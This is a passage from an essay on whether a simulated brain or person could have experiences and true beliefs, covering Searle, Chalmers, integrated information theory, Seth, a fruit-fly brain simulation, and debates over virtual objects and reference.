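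The last step of Searle's argument is doubtful because it assumes that if the whole system is inside the man, it can't understand anything that he doesn't. What is true of something inside a man need not be true of him; one of his cells can divide, for example, without his dividing. Chalmers, who thinks the system would understand Chinese, compares the man to someone with an ant inside his skull, whom we wouldn't expect to share the ant's experiences. Searle finds the idea of a second mind inside the man absurd, and it is strange, but his example shows only that the man doesn't understand Chinese.

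Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He allows that Martians might have minds based on a different chemistry, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But he denies that running a program could be enough on its own to produce a mind. He holds that the mind is as biological as lactation, and no one expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk.

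The storm example is no evidence about whether a simulated person could have experiences, because it only shows that people outside the simulation stay dry. Functionalists claim that a simulated toothache would hurt the simulated person, not the meteorologist running the program. Suppose rain blows in through the window of the simulated kitchen. The program cools the woman's skin and changes the signals that travel to her brain. The dispute is about whether she then feels wet.

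Two years before Searle, Dennett (1978) used a simulated hurricane to make a different point in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*. He imagines trying to refute a sceptic by writing a pain program. Nobody expects to get wet or windblown near a good simulation of a hurricane, and Dennett doesn't count this against the simulation, because a model isn't supposed to be indistinguishable from what it models. A pain program could therefore be an excellent model of pain without containing any pain.

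Dennett thought a robot couldn't have real pain either, but because of a problem with our concept of pain rather than with the robot. We believe pain is awful by its very nature and that people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain. Yet some patients given morphine report that the pain is still there but they no longer mind it. If our beliefs about pain contradict one another, nothing in a robot or a person could satisfy all of them. Dennett expected a good scientific theory of pain to eventually replace the ordinary concept, and he thought a robot could in principle fit such a theory.

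### A test for when simulating is doing

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) gives a rule for why a simulated calculator is a real calculator but a simulated storm is not a real storm. The rule is that a simulation of X is a real X if being an X is an organisational invariant, a property that survives any change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, replacing small parts with others that do the same job, and swapping a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one. If the property survives all such changes, a computer with the same pattern will have it too.

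The pattern is the functional organisation that the replacement argument holds fixed, and Chalmers calls a formal description of it a combinatorial-state automaton. A very small one has two parts, A and B, which can each be 0 or 1:

- next A = B
- next B = 1 − A

Starting from (0, 0), the automaton goes to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), and back to (0, 0). Two neurons, two water tanks, or two cells in a computer's memory could behave this way. A physical system implements the automaton if we can match the system's parts to the automaton's parts, A and B, so that the system's physical states reliably cause one another as the rules require. The rules must hold for every state the system could be in, including states that never occur. An automaton with 1,000 parts and ten values for each has 10^1000 possible overall states, so very few objects will implement it by accident.

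Calculation passes the test easily. A machine still calculates if we rebuild it in brass, so long as the digits that come out depend in the same way on the digits that go in. Even Searle says that his desk adding machine can calculate, although it has no idea what a number is. Chess also passes. People play it by post without sharing a board, and a simulated grandmaster would make legal moves and win real games. (If playing chess requires wanting to win, then part of it is a mental state, and we would have to settle whether simulations can have those.)

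A simulation of digestion is not an instance of digestion. Chalmers points out that if we gradually replaced a stomach's parts with pieces of metal that kept up the same pattern of interaction, it would eventually stop breaking down food and extracting energy. A simulated storm is not a storm either, because a storm needs wind and water, whatever pattern they move in.

Chalmers makes an exception for mental properties that depend on the surroundings. A man who knows that it is raining would no longer know it if we moved him somewhere dry, even if nothing in his brain changed. Seeing a physical cup also depends on the surroundings, so organisation alone can't guarantee it. But the program in the simulated kitchen reproduces the surroundings as well as the brain, so the woman there would be perceiving, provided that a virtual cup is something a person can see.

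Chalmers groups experience with calculation because of his neuron-replacement argument. We can apply the test to storms because we know what a storm consists of, but nobody knows what experience consists of, so we need some such argument to decide where it belongs. Searle could accept the test and group experience with digestion. Harnad (2012) takes a similar position in *The causal topography of cognition*, a reply to Chalmers, arguing that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition without implementing it.

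More recently, *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) has argued that experience is like a storm, in that simulating it doesn't produce it. The paper's example is a flawless simulation of a rainstorm, which predicts exactly where lightning will strike and how many inches of rain will fall but doesn't explain what being wet feels like. In the same way, a flawless simulation of a brain would reproduce the structure of its processing without explaining why there is a feeling of pain. This may well be true, but it is equally true of the living brain. A complete account of which neurons fire in a person with toothache doesn't explain why it hurts, and our belief that it hurts comes from having had toothache ourselves. If the lack of an explanation counted against computers having experience, it would count against brains having it as well.

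### Whether the computer has the right organisation

Suppose that experience does depend on organisation. It would still have to be true that a computer running a brain simulation has the organisation of a brain, and there are several relations that a computer could have to a brain. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish four:

- External simulation: someone interprets the computer's states as standing for the brain's, as meteorologists read air pressure off a column of numbers.
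- Implementation: the computer's physical states also follow one another in the way the computation requires, for all the inputs it might receive.
- Intrinsic realisation: those states are also real divisions in the machine, which affect how it responds when someone interferes with it, and are not merely groupings in an observer's code.
- Duplication: the computer also copies the brain's relevant physical make-up.

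The storm on the meteorologist's computer is an external simulation. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on computation at all, it requires intrinsic realisation, and a computer that achieved this would be conscious even if people called it a simulation.

They also revise an earlier proposal of their own about when two systems have the same organisation. On that proposal, two internal states x and y counted as the same state if

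b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every possible sequence of future inputs w,

where b_x(w) is the output that a system starting in state x would give after receiving w. This has the advantage that nobody has to interpret the states. But it looks only at what goes into the system and what comes out. A gigantic table that listed the right response to every possible history of inputs would have the same structure as a brain, and few people think that looking up entries in a table would produce experience. Kanai and Ma now compare what happens inside as well. They ask, for instance, how disturbing a feedback loop in the visual system would change later perception, and they require a simulation to respond to the same disturbance in the same way.

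Their conclusion is conditional, and they don't claim that any existing computer meets the condition. Someone who agrees with Searle will reject the "if", but the paper is right that we can't infer a lack of consciousness from the word "simulation". On their account, a sceptic should look for some structure that matters to consciousness and that the simulation lacks.

In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) grants substrate independence for the sake of argument but questions whether the hardware in Bostrom's scenario would have the right structure. He says a computer simulation can represent a brain in four ways. It solves equations about the brain, describes an imagined system that resembles the brain, and may draw pictures. The computer itself can also serve as a physical model, as a small car in a wind tunnel does for a large one. Solving equations about a brain doesn't make a computer like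 a brain, and pictures on a monitor have far too little detail, so any serious case for consciousness has to rest on the physical machine.

Beisbart argues that a computer accurately simulating a brain goes through states that correspond to the brain's, in the same order. Suppose the computer prints a line of numbers for each simulated moment. We can match each computer state with the line it causes, and each line with the class of brain states that fit its numbers. If the simulation is accurate, then whenever one computer state follows another, the matching brain states follow each other too. But this match is between overall states, so it doesn't show that the parts of the computer act on one another as the parts of the brain do.

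When an ordinary computer simulates two neurons, A and B, that act on each other, it stores a number for each in a separate memory cell, and neither cell affects the other. A processor fetches A's number, follows an instruction, and writes the result where B's number is stored. The stored instructions help cause every change, although nothing in the pair of neurons corresponds to them. The computer may also move A's number to a different memory cell during the simulation.

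Beisbart thinks this resemblance is too slight for substrate independence to apply, and he supports his view with a dilemma. The computer states that match conscious brain states have no natural physical property in common. If experience goes with all of these states, then a law of nature involves an extremely artificial property, like "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green if we examine them before a certain date and blue otherwise. If experience depends instead on the natural properties of the hardware, a computer that simulates a galaxy should be just as good a candidate for having experience as one that simulates a brain.

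Chalmers has a good reply to the point about memory cells. If a technician changed the number stored for A, the next number stored for B would change, and that is all the automaton's rules require. Neurons also affect each other indirectly, since at most synapses a chemical has to cross a gap, and we leave the chemical out when we describe the pattern. Computers also play chess even though the computer states in which the white king is in check are a similar jumble, with no natural property in common.

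Beisbart can answer that chess needs only the right moves in the right order, while experience may need more. In a note, he denies that the brain and the computer implement the same combinatorial-state automaton if we have to divide each into natural parts. Chalmers calls it a natural requirement that each element of the automaton correspond to a distinct region of the machine, though he allows for alternatives. An engineer could meet that requirement by giving every simulated neuron a permanent address, but the processor would still compute every change in the neurons' states. So Beisbart and Chalmers differ over whether the parts need only depend on one another in the right pattern or must also act on one another without a processor in between. Godfrey-Smith, who denies that computing the brain's rhythms amounts to having them, sides with Beisbart. He thinks the parts need the right relations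 to one another, not just relations that we can map onto those of neurons.

Beisbart limits his argument to general-purpose computers. He allows that a special computer whose electronic parts were connected like neurons might resemble a brain closely enough.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary computers by measuring physical causes directly. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, as a whole, constrain one another's past and future states more than they would if the system were divided. This quantity is called Φ (phi). To find it, one works out what each possible state of the system would lead to, cuts the connections between one group of parts and another, and sees how much difference the least damaging cut makes. The two neurons A and B would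 score above zero because each depends on the other, so any cut between them would remove some of that dependence. If A affected B but B had no effect on A, the pair would score zero.

Kanai and Ma report that Findlay and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a simple stored-program computer that could simulate another system, built from on-off units, with full functional equivalence. According to the theory, the two would still differ in consciousness, because loading a program changes what is stored in memory but not the wiring. If a few small clusters of circuits score above zero, the reasons have little to do with what the program simulates, and nothing in the machine corresponds to the unified experience of the woman in the kitchen.

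This is closer to functionalism than it appears. The theory allows silicon to be conscious if its parts physically affect one another as neurons do, so a person whose neurons were all replaced by suitable chips could keep her conscious experience. It would disagree with Chalmers about the clerk who simulates a whole brain on paper, because marks on paper don't physically affect one another.

Critics also object to what the theory implies about other systems. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Critics also note that a network without feedback loops could in principle match the behavior of any network with them over any limited stretch of time. Under the theory, the loop-free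 network is unconscious even if it describes its experiences in the same words, so no test of what systems do or say could confirm that it is unconscious. Defenders reply that they can test the theory on people, for example by comparing those who are awake with those in dreamless sleep, and then apply it to machines. But passing these tests would not show that the theory is right about computers, because a rival theory might fit the same human data and make a different prediction about computers.

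### Experience and staying alive

Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that computers may not be conscious because they are not alive. He starts from the predictive account of perception, but argues that the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive, which it does by predicting and controlling such things as heart rate, temperature and blood sugar. Seth thinks that emotions and the sense of being a self arise from these predictions, and that our experience of the outside world builds on them. This regulation extends down to single cells, which use energy to keep replacing their own materials.

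He also doubts that a brain contains anything like software. The same program can run on many computers because engineers keep what a program does separate from the details of the machine, which evolution had no reason to do. When a neuron fires, it also changes itself, consumes energy and has to clear away waste, and Seth sees no clean way to divide these processes into a computation and the material that carries it out. If there is no such division, it isn't clear what a simulation should copy. Seth claims only that consciousness is unlikely to come from computation alone, not that he has shown a conscious computer to be impossible.

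A functionalist can split this argument into two parts, one about regulation and one about metabolism. Controlling blood sugar is a pattern of detecting changes and correcting them. A simulated body could have a simulated blood-sugar level, and a simulated brain could keep it within limits and malfunction badly if it failed to. So if regulation matters because of how it shapes what the brain does, a detailed enough simulation can include it. Seth therefore has to rely on metabolism, meaning the actual use of energy by something that would otherwise fall apart, which no simulation can include. Metabolism clearly fails the test of organisational invariance, for the same reason as digestion.

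We still need to explain why an experience as of a red cup should depend on metabolism. Every being that we know to be conscious metabolises, but every such being also has neurons, contains carbon and descends from the same ancestors, so we can't tell from this which feature matters. Functionalists face the same problem, because we have never found the organisation of a human brain outside a living brain. Chalmers would appeal to the gradual replacement of neurons with artificial parts, and Seth could answer that a part that did everything a neuron does, including maintaining itself, would be another living cell. *Unplugging* similarly says that anyone who built a machine with real feelings would have created life, not a conscious AI.

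On Seth's view, the implant wearer and the envatted brain are the most likely of the five to experience a red cup, because both have living neurons. The envatted brain no longer has a real body to look after, though, so Seth's argument gives some reason to wonder what its experience would be like after a while. The emulated brain with a camera is a weaker candidate because it has nothing to keep alive, even though the cup in front of it is real.

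### A fly's brain in a computer

These disagreements already apply to a real, though modest, case. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly. They used a wiring diagram of more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections, which other researchers had traced in electron-microscope images of a single fly. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rises or falls when other neurons send it signals and otherwise leaks back to its resting level. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses the diagram shows, and its sign depends on whether the sending neuron is likely to excite or inhibit its neighbours.

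The researchers then made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire. In a living fly, these neurons respond when sugar touches the mouthparts or legs, and the fly extends its proboscis to feed. In the model, activity spread through the network until a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis fired, although the model included neither sugar nor a proboscis.

Shiu and colleagues tested the model by using it to predict which neurons would set off the motor neuron, then activating neurons of those types in live flies with light and watching whether the proboscis came out. The model also correctly predicted how different tastes interact, for instance that sugar and water share part of a pathway. When the researchers activated simulated touch-sensing neurons on the antennae, the activity spread to a circuit that flies use to groom their antennae. These results are impressive for a model that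 includes almost no information about individual neurons beyond their connections.

Felix Wang and colleagues (2025) later put a version of the fly's wiring diagram on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. These chips are neuromorphic, meaning that their design imitates some features of nervous systems. Other researchers have built detailed simulated fly bodies that walk under simulated gravity and that a brain model could control.

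It is fairly clear that the 2024 model doesn't feed, because nothing enters a stomach. Nor does it perceive sugar. There isn't even any virtual sugar, since the researchers set the firing of the sensory neurons directly. In the electrode study, stimulation likewise made a blind woman see an L when there was no L in the room. She still had a visual experience, so one can ask whether the model has an experience as of something sweet.

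Nobody knows whether a living fly has such an experience. If it does, a functionalist has good reasons to doubt that the model shares it, and these reasons don't depend on the model running on silicon. A hungry fly responds to sugar more readily than a full one, and a fly can learn to approach a smell that came with sugar. The model doesn't get hungry or learn. It leaves out the hormones and other chemicals that alter how neurons respond, as well as the direct electrical connections between some neurons, and it treats all its neurons as electrically alike. It therefore reproduces only a small part of whatever role sweetness plays in a fly's life. The model does slightly better by Kanai and Ma's standard, because activating neurons deep inside it has effects like those of activating the same neurons in a fly, so the resemblance isn't confined to inputs and outputs.

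Searle and Seth would say that the model tastes nothing, because it has none of a living brain's causal powers and doesn't need food. Integrated information theory and Beisbart's argument also give no reason to think it tastes anything when it runs on an ordinary computer, which could just as well simulate a galaxy. Both are harder to apply to the neuromorphic version. Its circuits are closer to the special hardware that Beisbart set aside, but each core of a Loihi chip updates many neurons in turn, so the simulated neurons still share hardware in a way that real neurons don't. Someone would have to analyse the chip itself to work out its Φ.

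If researchers added hunger, learning and a simulated body that needed simulated sugar, a functionalist would have fewer grounds for denying that the model tasted something, at least if flies do. Seth would still point out that it used no energy from food, and Tononi would still say that the answer depended on the computer's physical wiring.

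## What a simulated person's experiences and thoughts would be about

Suppose the functionalists are right, and the woman in the simulated kitchen has an experience as of a red cup and believes there is a cup on the table. There is no clay cup for this belief to be about, but part of the computer keeps track of a shape, a colour and a position, and when that part changes, so does what she seems to see. Some philosophers think this part of the computer is her cup. Others think the cup is a fiction, or that her beliefs about it are false because nothing in the computer is round or stands on a table. Lewis's test for seeing requires an experience to match the scene, so we can't apply it to her until we know which view is right.

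### Cups made of bits

Chalmers argues in *The Virtual and the Real* (2017) that virtual objects are real and that perceiving them is not an illusion. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers had already given an argument for a similar view, and it begins with physics. Suppose physicists discovered that electrons and photons were not basic, and that beneath them lay a level of bits changing according to simple rules. (The computer scientist Edward Fredkin proposed something like this.) Nobody would conclude that there had never been any cups. We would say that cups consist of molecules, molecules of particles, and particles of bits. The argument then goes as follows:

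1. Real cups could exist in a world where a computation underlies the particles.
2. Any computation detailed enough to simulate such a world, with an element for every particle, could be the one that underlies it.
3. It makes no difference what machinery carries out the computation, or whether somebody designed it as a simulation.
4. So people who have always lived in a simulation of this kind live among real cups, which consist of bits.

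He adds that the part of the computation that tracks the cup must affect people's experiences of the cup in the right way. If nobody is connected to a simulation, he is willing to call it just a simulation. The woman in the kitchen meets this condition as long as the program computes the cup first and then works out what she sees.

People who point out that a simulated storm is not wet will probably object to the third step. Chalmers can reply that he relies on our willingness to say that cups would still exist if physics had a computational basis, not on the general claim that simulating a thing produces it. Anyone who agrees that the cups would still exist in that case, but thinks they wouldn't exist if an engineer had set up the computation on purpose, has to explain why the engineer's purpose matters.

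A simulated woman and an engineer in the room where the computer stands use the word "cup" for different things. The engineer uses it for things like the mug on her desk, and nothing inside the computer is one of those. The woman uses it for the things she has always drunk from, which consist of bits. So the woman can be right when she says "there's a cup on the table", even though the engineer is also right when she says "there are no cups in there". Chalmers thinks some words, such as "friend" and "action", mean the same in both places, so the woman really acts when she reaches for the cup, and she has friends if the other people in her world are conscious.

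Chalmers doubts that there is a precise answer to which bits make up a simulated cup. But he points out that we can't say exactly which part of the quantum wave function is a chair either, and we don't doubt that there are chairs.

Chalmers holds that virtual objects have causal powers. The philosophers Hubert and Stephen Dreyfus agreed with him that most beliefs of people in the Matrix would be true, but made an exception for beliefs about causes, such as the belief that germs cause disease. Chalmers replies that virtual germs do cause virtual disease, because one state of the computer brings about another. In the same way, when a simulated woman knocks her cup off a table, what happens to the cup depends on what her hand did.

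### Cups as fictions

McDonnell and Wildman (2020) argue against Chalmers in *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?*. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, for whom a fiction is something that prescribes that we imagine things. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump in the bushes makes it true in their game that a bear is hiding there, even though no bear exists. Similarly, a real computer and its display prescribe that we imagine a cup. McDonnell and Wildman think this view treats virtual reality the same way as novels and paintings, and better describes what using it is like.

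This account is attractive for someone wearing a headset, who usually knows that she is playing along. It is harder to apply to the woman in the kitchen. She believes that there is a cup, just as she believes that she has hands; she isn't imagining it. Her hands and brain are also part of the simulation, so if everything the program computes is fictional, she is fictional too. A fictional person has no experiences, which contradicts our supposition that she has them. A fictionalist could say that her mind is real but her cup is not, on the grounds that a simulated mind is like a simulated calculator and a simulated cup is like a simulated storm. But then her mind is causally connected to something real in the computer, and we still need a reason to deny that this is what she calls a cup.

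One possible reason, which Jesper Juul gives in *Virtual Reality: Fictional All the Way Down*, is that designers of virtual objects always choose what to include. Even a very detailed virtual car lacks fuel, chemical reactions and atoms, so some aspects of it remain fictional. If the program in the kitchen stores only the cup's shape, weight and colour, the cup has no molecules, though the woman probably believes it does.

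Chalmers discusses a simulation like this, which leaves out everything microscopic. He compares it to a world in which cups and tables aren't made of anything smaller. People there would have false beliefs about chemistry, but they would still have cups. That seems fair, since people had true beliefs about cups long before they had any about molecules. Chalmers could also imagine a simulation that did include the molecules. Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, complains about moves of this kind. He thinks the simulation hypothesis seems plausible in large part because its defenders can easily make an imaginary computer more sophisticated whenever someone objects. This is a reasonable complaint about whether we are in a simulation, but it has less force here, because we have already supposed that the simulation exists and are asking what would be true of a person in it.

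### What a brain in a vat means by "vat"

Chalmers's view requires the woman's word "cup" to refer to something in a computer. Hilary Putnam suggested in 1981 that the same might be true of the words used by a brain in a vat. He began with an ant that crawls across some sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never come across Churchill, so it hasn't drawn a picture of him. Putnam concluded that resemblance is not enough to make one thing represent another. He thought that words and mental images, like lines in the sand, need some connection with what they represent.

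He then imagined a universe in which all thinking beings have always been brains in vats, looked after by automatic machinery. His argument that such a brain could not truly say what it is runs roughly like this:

1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if the people who use it have had the right sort of causal contact with things of that kind, or with other things in terms of which they can describe it.
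2. The brain has never had such contact with vats. What prompts it to say "vat" is whatever in the computer gives it experiences as of vats.
3. So its word "vat" does not refer to real vats. If the word refers to anything, it refers to virtual ones.
4. When the brain says "I am a brain in a vat", it is therefore not saying that it is in a real vat. If it is talking about virtual vats, what it says is false, because it isn't in one of those.
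5. So the sentence is not true when a lifelong brain in a vat says it.
6. The sentence is not true when an ordinary person says it either, because ordinary people are not brains in vats.

If these are the only possibilities, then anyone who says "I have always been a brain in a vat" is saying something false, so we can apparently rule out that scenario just by thinking about what the words mean.

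One might object to the second step that the brain is in constant contact with a vat, since it floats in one. Putnam answered that the vat helps to cause everything the brain says, by keeping it alive, and so has no more connection to the word "vat" than to any other word. A better objection is that somebody presumably wrote the program. If the programmers knew about real vats, the brain's word might refer to vats through them, as a child's word "volcano" refers to volcanoes through her teacher. Putnam avoided this objection by stipulating that nobody designed the machinery. The ordinary version of the story does have programmers, though the brain has never spoken to them and doesn't mean to use words as they do.

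Chalmers thinks that Putnam's argument may be correct but does little to remove the worry. "The Matrix" is the name of a system in a film, so a person can be sure she isn't in the Matrix and still wonder whether she is in something like it. "Brain" and "vat" are similar, he suggests, because they refer to kinds of thing in the speaker's own surroundings. He compares them to "water" in Putnam's Twin Earth example, in which another planet's seas contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants use "water" to refer to that liquid, not to ours.

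But we can describe the brain's situation in words whose meaning does not depend on the speaker's surroundings. Chalmers defines "envatted" as having a mind that receives its inputs from, and sends its outputs to, a computer simulation of a world. He thinks a lifelong brain in a vat could mean the same thing by this word as anyone else, and could correctly think "I am envatted". The simulated woman could likewise correctly think that she was in a simulation, even if her word "laptop" referred only to virtual laptops.

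Putnam's first premise doesn't establish that her word "cup" refers to anything, either. Causal contact may be necessary for reference without being enough. Eighteenth-century chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things gave off. They had plenty of contact with fires, but the word referred to nothing. A fictionalist could say that "cup" in the kitchen fails to refer in the same way, but the comparison isn't very close. "Phlogiston" failed to refer because nothing did what phlogiston was supposed to do, whereas something in the woman's world does nearly everything she expects of a cup. It keeps its shape, holds her coffee and breaks if she drops it, unless doing these things requires real clay and coffee.

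### People who have not always been in a simulation

If contact helps determine what words refer to, a person's history matters. Chalmers describes a man who was connected to a simulation only yesterday. It seems to him that he has flown to Las Vegas and is gambling in a casino, but he is in a laboratory in Tucson. He learned his words in the ordinary world, so he believes that he is in the ordinary Las Vegas, and he is wrong. For the same reason, a brain removed from a human skull yesterday still means a physical cup by "cup". There isn't one in front of it, so its belief that there is a red cup on the table is false, though its memories of earlier cups are true.

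The reverse is true for someone who came into existence yesterday, along with the simulation and a full set of memories. She has only ever had contact with virtual cups, so Chalmers thinks most of her beliefs about the present are true, although her memories are of a past that never happened.

| History | What "cup" refers to, on Chalmers's view | "There is a red cup here" | "I had a red cup last year" |
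|---|---|---|---|
| Always envatted, in a complete simulation | Virtual cups | True | True |
| Envatted yesterday | Physical cups | False | True |
| Created yesterday with the simulation | Virtual cups | True | False |

This complicates the case of the simulated woman if she began as a copy of somebody's living brain. If a copy inherits the meanings of the original's words, then on her first morning in the kitchen she still means physical cups by "cup", much like the brain envatted yesterday. After forty years of drinking from virtual cups, she presumably means virtual cups. It is hard to say when the meaning changes, and it may not change on any particular day. She could have the same experience as of a red cup both times, yet her belief that there is a red cup in front of her could be false on the first morning and true forty years later.

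Whether the woman's beliefs are true also depends on how much the program computes. She may believe that her cup came from a factory and that her sister lives across town. If the program computes only the kitchen, both beliefs are false, even if she is right that the cup is there. Chalmers compares this to *The Truman Show*, whose hero has grown up on the set of a television show without knowing it. Truman is right about the tables and chairs around him but wrong about almost everything farther away. Chalmers thinks living in a partial simulation like this is worse than living in a complete one.

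Schwitzgebel suggests that many simulations might be small, perhaps covering a single city, with false news from elsewhere and false memories of trips. In his reply, Chalmers asks where the memories would come from. A New Yorker who remembers a visit to San Francisco remembers streets, meals and conversations, and the obvious way to produce such memories is to simulate San Francisco. Phone and video calls make it even harder to keep the simulation small. But he accepts that there could be a very short simulation of someone who has just woken up and hasn't yet thought about anything far away. So a simulated person might be right about her cup but wrong in believing she has a sister, though it would take a lot of computing to keep her from discovering the mistake.

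### Whether a virtual cup can be round

Horgan's objection concerns words that, in his view, can't change their meaning in this way, such as "round" in the woman's thought that her cup is round and stands on the table. According to *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Horgan holds that experience itself acquaints us with spatial properties like roundness. This idea goes back to his earlier work with John Tienson (Horgan and Tienson 2002), which opposes the common view that what an experience is like is independent of what it is about. They hold that what it is like to see a cup includes the cup's seeming round and a certain distance away.

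The simulated woman's experience is like that of a woman in an ordinary kitchen, so both women attribute the same roundness to their cups. But the part of the computer that tracks the simulated woman's cup isn't round, and it isn't on top of the part that tracks the table. Horgan concludes that a brain in a vat has mostly false beliefs about its surroundings, and the same reasoning applies to the simulated woman.

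Chalmers agrees that this is partly right. He calls the properties that experience seems to present to us "Edenic". In Eden, an apple would be covered in a simple, primitive redness, just as it appears to be. We have learned from science that apples have no such quality, but we still correctly call them red because they have the physical properties that make them look red. Chalmers says the same about space. In Eden, space would be Euclidean, the same for every observer, and fundamental. According to physics, real space is not Euclidean, distances depend on how the observer is moving, and space may not be fundamental. It is still true that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. If ordinary claims about colour and size can be true without Edenic colour or space, he argues, they can be true in a simulation too.

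Horgan himself accepts this two-level account for colour. He thinks our experiences of colour are always inaccurate but our judgements about colour are often true. So he needs a reason to treat space differently. Chalmers reports that Horgan limits which properties could count as space, and that a computer's properties fall outside those limits, but Chalmers does not find the limits clear or well supported.

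He himself proposes that space is whatever plays the role of space. He includes three things in that role: objects move continuously through space, nearby objects affect each other more, and objects at a certain distance cause experiences as of things at that distance. In the simulated kitchen, numbers stored in the computer play this role. As the woman slides the cup along the table, its stored position changes gradually, it can knock over only what is near it, and it looks farther away as it moves away from her.

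The philosopher Christopher Peacocke doubts that the first two conditions are enough. He imagines a two-dimensional world of sounds, in which sounds can move up and down in pitch and affect only other sounds of similar pitch. Pitch in this world meets the conditions about motion and interaction, but he says it is still not a dimension of space. Chalmers admits that the case is unclear if nobody experiences pitch as a direction. But he thinks that if we found out that one of the three dimensions we see and move in had been pitch all along, we would say we had learned what that dimension consists of, not that space has only two dimensions.

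Chalmers's position on size and distance seems stronger than Horgan's, because Horgan would have to say that our own beliefs about space could be false even though our physics predicts everything we observe. However, Peacocke's example shows how much Chalmers depends on the third condition, which is about experience. There would be less reason to think that a simulation without conscious beings contained any space.

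Even if Horgan were right about roundness, the woman might still perceive a real digital object, but be under a lasting illusion about its shape and place. To show that she is hallucinating, Horgan also has to deny that she perceives any genuine object. According to Chalmers, Horgan does deny this, but the argument about space doesn't establish it.

### Symbols and what they stand for

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anything in a computer could mean something to the computer itself. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find each word explained only by more Chinese words. Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that any meaning its symbols have comes from the people who interpret them.

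His solution was to connect some of the symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "striped horse". A robot with a camera might therefore have grounded symbols. On this account, the emulated brain with a camera has at least the beginnings of a connection between its word "cup" and cups.

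The simulated woman has no camera. Harnad denies that simulating a robot and its world would ground the robot's symbols. The computer would contain more symbols, which we could interpret as a robot, a cup and the robot seeing the cup. He thinks nothing in the computer would actually see, any more than a simulated aeroplane actually flies.

The usual reply, which Chalmers also gave to Godfrey-Smith about the brain's rhythms, is that the states we interpret in this way affect one another whether or not anybody interprets them. If a technician changes the stored colour of the cup from red to green, the states of the woman's simulated visual system change, and soon afterwards she says "green". The same electrical events would occur even if nobody alive knew how to interpret them. In a printed dictionary, by contrast, changing the entry for "zebra" would not affect the entry for "horse".

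Chalmers's reply answers the charge that all the connections exist only in an interpreter's mind. It doesn't connect the woman's word to ceramic cups, but Chalmers never claimed it did. Harnad can still say that a causal link between two parts of a computer is not a link between a perceiver and the world, and that real sensing requires a device that converts light or sound into signals. But the woman's word needs to be connected to whatever is in her surroundings, and if they can include a virtual cup, she needs a connection to that cup, not to light from our world. Harnad's objection and Chalmers's reply therefore both depend on whether the computer really contains anything except symbols.

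Supposing that the simulated person has experience also weakens Harnad's case. If Horgan and Tienson are right that experience is already about things, then she is not like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Harnad would reject the supposition, but he would then be disputing whether a computer could have experience, and we could no longer use the grounding problem to argue that her experience was about nothing.

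### What Kemple concedes

Kemple, though a follower of Poinsot, disagrees with the fictionalists and accepts that a person in virtual reality has a real relation to the objects there. In his Lyceum Institute essay he adds that such an object has its own reality, which he calls "socially and digitally constituted", even though it is not a thing in itself.

Chalmers could accept most of this. Both he and Kemple say that the person's experience has a digital object and that a relation to this object really exists. They disagree about what the object can do. Kemple uses a Thomist distinction between a thing, which exists whether or not anybody is aware of it, and an object, which exists as something somebody is aware of. He holds that virtual objects have no efficacy of their own. They present the form of a cup or a cliff without its powers, and they affect us as things do only because they look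 convincing enough, as when a person steps back from a virtual cliff because she takes it for a real one.

Chalmers thinks virtual objects have causal powers that don't depend on anyone believing in them. Suppose a bridge in an online game collapses overnight, when nobody is playing, and the first players to arrive in the morning can't cross the river. Their beliefs about the bridge had nothing to do with its collapse. Kemple can answer that a computer, not the bridge, caused all of this. Chalmers will say that the bridge consists of what the computer was doing, so it has effects just as a stone bridge does, even though a stone bridge's effects could also be credited entirely to its particles.

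Aquinas held that artefacts get their powers from the natural materials people make them from, so a ceramic cup owes its solidity to the clay. A Thomist therefore can't simply reply that a stone bridge is a thing in its own right. A virtual cup similarly owes its powers to the hardware, so the Thomist has to explain why silicon can't do for a virtual cup what clay does for an ordinary one. He might say that clay takes on the shape of a cup, while silicon only takes on states that correspond to that shape, which would bring him close to Horgan's view.

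The social side of Kemple's description also has no real counterpart in Chalmers's account. Fraser, who defends a view called virtual socialism, observes that virtual reality has a messy relationship to digital reality and can be inconsistent. A game might treat a door as locked in one scene and open in another at the same moment, although the computer's states can't contradict each other. If players agree about which is correct, the facts about the door seem to depend partly on the players. This is a good reason to doubt that every virtual object in today's games is simply a digital object, but a complete and consistent simulation would not need its inhabitants to settle such questions.

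Kemple's concession is also narrower than Chalmers's view because it covers only people with living bodies and a past outside the simulation. If we did not exist as the beings we take ourselves to be, he says, we could say nothing about our situation. So he doesn't grant that a simulated woman would have a real relation to her cup. But if she existed and had experience, it would be hard for him to deny that she had such a relation, because he holds that any object of awareness stands in some relation to whoever is aware of it.

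### Checking from the inside

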